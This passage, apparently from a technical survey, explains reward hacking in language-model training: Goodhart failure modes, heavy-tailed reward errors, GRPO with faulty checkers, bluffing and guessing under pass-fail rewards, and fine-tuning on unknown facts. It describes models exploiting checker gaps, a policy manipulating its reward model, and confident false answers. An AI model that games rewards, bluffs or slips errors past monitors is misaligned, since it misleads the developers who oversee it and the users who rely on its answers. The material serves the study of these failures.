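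Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches responses unlike those the measure was learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better among the compared responses, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training will then produce answers far past the length at which this holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes: the measure may be a simplification that fits only the familiar range, or the world may behave differently outside that range, as a wind gauge does in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to foresee because the relationship can change abruptly. Gao and colleagues expected it to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

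Causal failure occurs when optimisation changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades directly, after which the grades no longer measure learning.

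Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. The usual example is the bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be another example. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, weren't powerful enough to do this, and they warned that the trends they found might not hold for policies that were.

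### Why a safe proxy is so rare

All four kinds assume that the measure differs from the goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define exactly when optimisation is safe despite this difference. They call a true reward and its proxy (the measure that training uses) hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

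In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if it may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, gets a proxy reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with probability 0.5, gets a lower proxy reward of 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

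A language model always acts at random in this sense, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers the set of all such policies. If a pair of rewards is unhackable on that set, either one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. The proof is short for policies that can flip a coin at the outset. An unhackable pair must share a best policy and a worst policy, since otherwise the two rewards would rank their respective best or worst policies in opposite orders. If we play the shared best policy with probability λ and the shared worst policy otherwise, both rewards rise steadily with λ. Any other policy equals some mixture in true reward and some mixture in proxy reward. Suppose those are the mixtures at λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5. Then the true reward ranks the policy above the mixture at 0.6 and the proxy ranks it below, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore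 give the same λ for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, however small, so it still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For any finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so its policies don't fill an open region and the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. For infinite sets without an open region, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

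The definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. A hackable proxy may therefore never be hacked. In their example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They advise treating a learned reward as a means of training a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

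*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising for the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict. In the jumper example, the learned reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.59 under the starting policy, which seems reasonably high. The policy at strength 1 is reward hacking by this definition, but the policy at strength 0.5 is not.

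### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

Developers who accept that their reward model can be hacked rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the model's scores are reliable. Whether that works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful, and that long-tailed gaps make Goodhart's law more likely to apply.

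Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work this out for the KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵏᵗ, and otherwise it is light-tailed. Suppose rewards average 0 under the starting policy. Build a new policy that behaves like the old one, except that with probability 10/t it gives a response whose reward exceeds t. Its average reward is then about 10 or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly

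(10/t) · log( (10/t) / P(reward > t under the starting policy) )

so everything depends on how rare the extreme responses were to begin with. The table works this out for three kinds of tail.

| Level t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (chance 1/t³) | KL, exponential tail (chance e⁻ᵗ) | KL, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

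With a heavy tail, the policy can reach the same high average reward with almost no KL divergence by putting a little probability on ever rarer and more extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed reward, any target average and any KL limit above 0. Their proof extends to models that generate text token by token because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the extreme rewards come from the reward model's errors and true value has a light tail, the policy's average true value stays about where it started, since nearly all its responses are unchanged. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. It is an example of what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation achieves nothing, while the jumper example ends in the strong form, in which optimisation does damage.

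Light tails reverse the result under extra conditions. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without bound. The jumper example has no tail, since its scores stop at 3, but its true value still falls. It violates the independence condition because the reward model's one large error is on the worst response. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice too, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption don't work.

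They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and of 16,000 sequences from a chat model mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one of the random-text results was ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best sequence they found would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and a reward gain of less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two small models have light-tailed rewards, and so probably light-tailed errors, but later models may differ.

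The theorem also does not predict which policy training will find. The dangerous policies are one family among many that score well, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence grow together. A fixed KL limit worries them more. Under such a limit, a policy that already gets a high reward from occasional extreme responses can raise it by making those responses more extreme, but it must then reduce its KL divergence elsewhere. It loses less reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses than by hacking less. Capping the reward or using a light-tailed one removes the catastrophic case.

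### How much gain the comparisons can support

The jumper's bleach response got its bad score because labellers rarely saw it, which suggests that more comparisons should permit more optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that true reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later falls, but they had no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

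They reduce the problem to picking a response from a large pool. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p, so p stands for how far comparisons made on some prompts help with others. The developer has M comparisons, made without knowing the prompt to come, and a KL budget K measured from a base policy that chooses without regard to reward. For any policy, however it uses the comparisons, the gain in average true reward over the base policy is at most

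s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K limits the gain because it limits how far the policy can depart from a blind choice. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen response is a normal draw with standard deviation s. A standard inequality relating KL divergence to averages then gives gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, so the gain is at most s√(2K).

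M limits the gain because the labels contain information only about the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the new prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most s√(2 log N) in expectation.

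Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that nearly attains the upper bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws about eᴷ of the suitable ranked responses at random and picks the highest. Taking the best of k random candidates adds at most log k in KL divergence, so the policy stays within the budget. For large K and M, its gain approaches s√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the bound. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy ranks responses by their share of wins, and the loss from misranking goes to zero as the number of responses grows.

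Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the ceiling only slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 4.17 standard deviations above the base policy. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.69. Doubling the original ceiling would require 2pM to rise from 6,000 to more than a quadrillion.

In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, and the researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. On 128 new prompts they used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses (here up to 8,192) and keeps the one the trained reward model scores highest. For each number of comparisons M, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any N. With the smallest reward model and clean labels,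 a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Replacing best-of-N with the exponential formula for p*, applied to the sampled responses, gave nearly the same fits. Noise that changed a third of the labels lowered the share explained by the √(log M) curve to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't settle the exact form of the law. For the smallest reward model, log M fits about as well as √(log M), at 99.0% with clean labels and slightly better than √(log M) with noisy ones. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fits better by small but statistically significant margins. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement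 learning, and Aouad and colleagues name both as next steps. They also found that real scores aren't quite normally distributed, with longer tails on the low side, so the fit holds somewhat beyond the assumptions of the proof.

The theorem implies that optimisation should stop at a KL divergence that grows like log(pM). Stopping earlier wastes information in the comparisons, while continuing can't bring any further gain and exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so developers can use the rule to adjust a KL budget when their data grow, but not to set the initial one. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence (nats are the units when the logarithms are natural). In best-of-N sampling the KL divergence is about log N − 1, so twice as many comparisons justify roughly twice as many candidates.

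The theorem explains a plateau better than a fall. The proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, which already includes the Bayesian discount, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Trained reward models lack this property, as the bleach score of 3 shows, and how sharply the true reward drops past the peak depends on how far they are from having it. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the rule for its position rests on the proof. Nor does the figure carry over between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL budget tuned on best-of-N would probably stop a PPO run too early.

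## Rewards from automatic checks, and the theory of a faulty checker

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared. A checker applies one fixed rule to every response, so it does not extrapolate. But if the rule accepts some incorrect responses, they earn the full reward throughout training.

### How GRPO turns passes and failures into updates

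Developers often train on pass-or-fail rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO. In place of PPO's value function, GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt, which saves the memory that a second network would take. One round works like this:

1. Sample a group of responses to a prompt from the current policy.
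2. Run the checker on each response, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update, and the standard version also includes the KL penalty.

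Suppose the model attempts the baker problem eight times and two attempts end at 73. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by seven instead of eight gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

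| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. In a group of eight with one pass, the positive advantages add up to 2.65, about 66% of the total of 4 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the totals would be 0.875 and 2, or about 44%.

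Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one of the two passing responses reached 73 through two slips that cancel, training reinforces both slips as strongly as the sound steps in the other. Training also discourages the correct multiplication in a failing response that slipped in the subtraction. It can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many responses.

### Why a problem the model never solves gives no signal

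If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the group average (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) calls this failure gradient starvation. It does little harm beyond the computation used when every attempt passes, since the model already solves the problem. It matters more when every attempt fails, because the model still has something to learn.

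If the model solves a problem with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this for groups of 16 attempts. At p = 0.1, 18.5% of the groups contain no success, and at p = 0.2 only 2.8% do. For a problem that the model solves once in a million tries, about one group in 62,500 would contain a success. Until one does, GRPO's reward signal for that problem is exactly zero.

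*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that in training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, 83% of responses earned no reward and 74% of groups gave no learning signal. Its worked example uses groups of four. If successes had been spread evenly over the problems, about 47% of such groups would have failed completely, since 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47. The reported 74% suggests that the model solved some problems fairly often and others almost never.

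*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This fits the idea that a lack of signal holds back training, but a weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation doesn't establish which causes the other.

*What Broke & Why* recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because the range of useful prompts narrows as the model improves. As remedies, it suggests a reward with a range of values or an algorithm that rejects unanimous groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which resamples such groups. Resampling directs computation to problems the model sometimes solves, so problems it never solves drop out of training.

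A graded reward can help when partial success is measurable. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes training a question-answering agent in groups of four with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer. The total reward never rose above 0.2, the portion given for correct formatting. When the researchers switched to a score for word overlap with the reference, the rewards within groups differed and the model had a training signal by step 5. However, overlap is a looser measure, so a wrong answer that shares words with the right one now gets some reward.

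*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes dropping the group average and giving every correct response +1 and every incorrect one −1. A group in which every response fails then pushes the model away from what it just tried. According to a theorem in the paper, this push on average raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. But the average push is proportional to the gradient of p, the chance of a correct response, and that gradient shrinks as p does. For a problem the model solves once in a million tries, almost all that remains is random pushes away from the wrong answers it sampled, and these nearly cancel. The method therefore recovers a training signal on hard problems but can't replace a demonstration of a solution the model would never find.

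### When accepted errors spread

So far the checker has been right every time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens when it isn't. They sort responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and they make three simplifying assumptions:

- The checker and the mix of prompts stay the same throughout training.
- The checker never rejects a correct response.
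- Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time, without sampling noise.

Let C be the probability of a correct response and E the probability of an accepted error. The average reward is the acceptance rate, a = C + E, so it doesn't depend on how a divides into C and E. Under these assumptions, acceptance can only rise, but correctness can rise or fall. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of responses and a fifth of the accepted responses are wrong, so 48% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 70% and the wrong share to a quarter, correctness rises to 52.5%. If the wrong share rises to 35% instead, correctness falls to 45.5%, although the reward rises by the same amount.

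To find when the wrong share q = E/a grows, Moya and colleagues use the direction in weight space that raises the probability of each kind of response fastest. Call these directions u for correct responses, v for accepted errors and w for rejected responses. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

(v − u) · (u − w) + q |v − u|² > 0

The first term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether moving from rejected towards correct responses also favours accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. If u and v are the same, that share doesn't change.

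The condition becomes simple for a policy with one response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score, where a softmax turns the scores into probabilities (exponentiate each score and divide by the total). Raising the correct response's score moves probability to it at a rate C(1 − C). Part of that, CE, comes from the accepted error and leaves acceptance unchanged. The gain in acceptance is therefore C(1 − C − E) = C(1 − a), and by the same reasoning it is E(1 − a) for the accepted error. Training changes each score in proportion to these gains, so log(E/C), the difference between the two scores, changes at the rate

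(1 − a)(E − C)

Accepted errors increase relative to correct responses only if they already outnumber them. The general condition gives the same result, because its two terms, −1 and 2q, have a positive sum when q is above one half. The table shows the results of these equations from three starting points until the checker accepts 99% of responses.

| Correct at start | Accepted errors at start | Rejected at start | Correct at 99% acceptance | Accepted errors at 99% acceptance |
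|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 95% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 4% | 95% |

Since both kinds earn the same reward, training reinforces whichever kind the model produces more often. In the last row, correctness rises to about 12% before it falls, so a developer who measured it early would have seen an improvement.

In real networks, which don't have a separate score for each response, a minority of accepted errors can grow. Moya and colleagues tested this in a toy problem in which a policy chooses among listed responses described by a few numerical features. At the start of every run, the checker accepted two thirds of the responses, and 30% of the accepted ones were wrong. The researchers varied only the features of the rejected responses, which changes the first term of the condition. The second term always started at 1.2. Correctness fell early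 in training when the first term started at +1, fell later when it started at −1, and rose throughout when it started at −3. To predict a faulty checker's effect, a developer would therefore need to know how the network represents the rejected responses as well as how often the errors occur.

The outcome also depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random or systematic. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a model of GRPO by Rad and colleagues in which a noisy checker reverses learning only if it accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones. A checker that passed 20% of wrong answers at random and 90% of right ones would still train the model toward right answers, because wrong answers would get less reward on average. Moya and colleagues consider a checker that always passes certain wrong responses, so those responses get the same reward as correct ones.

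### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training records alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice wrong responses that the checker accepted, even if the records include every prompt, response, reward, probability and weight update. Suppose two possible worlds have the same checker and the same random choices in training, but every accepted response is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training starts from the same model in both, so it samples the same responses, gets the same rewards and makes the same updates. Because the two records are identical at every step, a monitor that reads only the record raises an alarm either in both worlds or in neither, and is therefore wrong in one of them.

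Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't show which ones. If the correct accepted responses were wrong and the wrong ones correct, the record would again be unchanged, but any judgement about a particular response that was right in the first case would be wrong in the second. An update computed from the record that makes accepted errors rarer in one case makes correct responses rarer in the other, so no such method can guarantee fewer errors without loss of correct responses.

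A KL penalty limits how much the probability of errors that the checker accepts can change, but it doesn't determine whether that probability rises or falls. If the KL divergence from the starting model is at most 0.02, the probability can't have moved by more than 10 percentage points, by Pinsker's inequality.

The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling of accepted responses as right or wrong, but some monitors may still work. A monitor that uses knowledge of the task has information that isn't in the rewards. For example, someone who knows arithmetic can see that 14 × 12 = 158 is wrong even if the checker accepted it. The result shows that more logging or a better-tuned penalty can't substitute for that knowledge.

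### Auditing some of the accepted responses

Moya and colleagues propose auditing accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. They use the audited errors to estimate the direction in weight space that makes accepted errors more probable, and subtract it from the update. If they audit only a fraction of responses, they divide each audited error's contribution by the chance that it was audited, so that the estimate is right on average. Before subtracting, they remove the part of this direction that would also change the acceptance rate. The subtraction then doesn't immediately change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so any probability that accepted errors lose goes to correct responses.

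They prove that a strong enough correction makes accepted errors rarer and correct responses more common if the audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce. Partial audits can also work if the audited errors are similar enough to the rest.

They also tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. Each prompt gave a rule that replaces each of six digits with two digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The checker compared only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 responses in each. They tried two mixtures, and the table gives average results on test prompts over five runs for one of them, with the starting model for comparison.

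| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Accepted errors outnumbered correct responses at the start and came to dominate, as the simple softmax case would suggest. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Subtracting the error direction without first removing the part that affects acceptance reached similar final accuracy, but more slowly.

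The experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut, but the researchers had taught the model that shortcut and put it in every prompt. Other experiments test whether models find such shortcuts by themselves. Few audits were needed, probably in part because the experiment was designed so that nearly all the errors were of one kind. A checker with many gaps would need audits that cover each of them. The audits were also easy here because the researchers could compute the right answer, whereas in ordinary training an audit may require the work that the checker was meant to save.

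The assumption that the checker never rejects a correct response is also optimistic. A checker that matches answers against a key may reject "half" when the key has 0.5. Moya and colleagues show that if such rejections happen, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer, because training also discourages the correct responses that the checker rejects.

### Why a guess scores at least as well as "I don't know"

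A checker can also encourage bad answers even if it never accepts a wrong one. Suppose a response earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and the model has a probability p of guessing correctly. A guess earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more whenever p is above 0. This holds even when p is 1/365, as in guessing a stranger's birthday.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models keep making confident false statements after fine-tuning. They compare a model that admits uncertainty with a similar one that guesses whenever it is uncertain. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and one guess in ten is right, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 64 but gives 36 false answers. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave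 three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which developers optimise for. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely cited ones that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench. When the same scoring supplies the training reward, it directly encourages guessing. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one right guess, three wrong guesses and four admissions of ignorance. GRPO gives the right guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven responses −0.38, so training discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a false answer. If no guess is right, all the advantages are zero, and the wrong guesses are not penalised.

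Kalai and colleagues propose changing how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability p of being correct earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above 0 only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Reinforcement learning won't necessarily reach that policy.

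### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov study training with a reward of this kind, where one answer earns a fixed amount without a check and another earns more, but only if the checker confirms it. In their main example, the model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers that the function is buggy, it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can verify. No set of tests can prove a function correct, so the answer "correct" always earns a fixed amount b, even when the model is bluffing about a buggy function.

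Let r be the reward for a valid counterexample, b the reward for an unchecked answer, and p the probability that the model's counterexample is valid. The average reward for an honest attempt is then pr. If pr is less than b, training on any group that contains both honest attempts and bluffs pushes the model towards bluffing on average. If pr is greater than b, it pushes the model towards honesty. One model gave valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a valid counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer to avoid favouring bluffing.

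They tested this prediction in seven settings with code, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant problems. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. At pr/b = 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, all four runs fell to 6–48% honest answers, then recovered to 68–85%. Training had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought pr/b above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. Control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward the starting model would earn from the checker. All nine control runs that started below 1 collapsed, because valid attempts earned no more than invalid ones.

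A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. Since the same weights produce the answer for buggy and correct functions, a strong push towards "buggy" also affects answers about correct functions. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, compared with 80% and 74% before training. When pr/b is just above 1, correct functions first teach the model to answer "correct", and its honesty on buggy functions falls until it has learned those cases. At 1.25, the code models' honesty on buggy functions fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for verified answers and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. In their tests on logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed mostly honest at reward levels that, when used from the start, made the same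 models' honesty collapse or dip sharply.

The models that collapsed still had information about the right answer. For one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations from before reinforcement learning. When they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, it ranked a randomly chosen solvable puzzle above an unsolvable one 92% to 99% of the time, even though the models gave nearly the same answer to both.

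The results come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and many settings have only one run on each side of the threshold. The experiments also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The paper calculates that, on one of its models, the usual division would move the threshold to the point where the two rewards are equal.

For mathematics problems, the model got a fixed reward for "I don't know", 1 point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one. The starting model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the theory predicts that it will stop answering when the penalty exceeds 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. It kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and stopped almost entirely at about 9. At a penalty of 9, a model that judged each question separately should still answer those it is more than 90% sure of, and a model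 with 70% accuracy on grade-school problems is probably that sure of many of them. Training instead pushed the model towards the same choice, answering or saying "I don't know", on every question.

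## Experiments with demonstrations

The theorems about imitation concern models that copy their demonstrators closely. Developers often fine-tune on far too few examples to produce such a model, so the result depends heavily on what the base model learned in pretraining.

### A cheap chat assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons. They collected 750 of the demonstrations from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained on human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4.

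Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with users. Their best evidence comes from multi-turn dialogue. Their model LIMA, fine-tuned without any such dialogue, failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues to the training set, the new model failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model much about the world, so it probably had the ability already. On a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind left ChatGPT's grades for the responses about the same, while filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

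The weak point is the use of crowd workers as judges. In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and factual recall, the models trained on these conversations did no better than their base models, and on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, they did worse.

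| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Style, on the other hand, transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitation model's responses to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary. All of it was wrong, but a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject couldn't tell.

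The last row of the table shows that imitation can transfer ability on a narrow range of tasks. Training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model, and developers have since pursued both.

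### Facts the model doesn't know

Copying a better-informed model may also teach the student to make things up. When a demonstration states a fact that the student hasn't learned, training rewards the student for giving an answer it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the base model knew, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten different sets of sample questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

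The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After that it fell. A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

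By this formula, when half of the training facts are unknown to the model, learning them lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the training set. When all of the training facts were unknown, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on questions about kinds of fact that were not in the training set.

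Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, whereas the model that always answered got 43% right and 57% wrong. Accuracy on the answered questions was the same after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but they think fine-tuning does more than set a format. In their comparison, fine-tuning on facts the base model got right only some of the time gave the highest accuracy, 43.6%. Fine-tuning on facts the model always got right gave 40.5%, although the format was identical.

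Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short answers, and made 50 passes over the training data, many more than developers usually make. Gudibande and colleagues made only one pass, so unknown facts probably don't explain the fall on Natural Questions. Their own explanation, a mismatch between conversational training data and a short-answer test, seems likelier. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on the mechanism, describes a finding that once a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta applied the lesson when it fine-tuned Llama 3, by keeping the examples consistent with what the model knew from pretraining.

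### Students that beat their teachers

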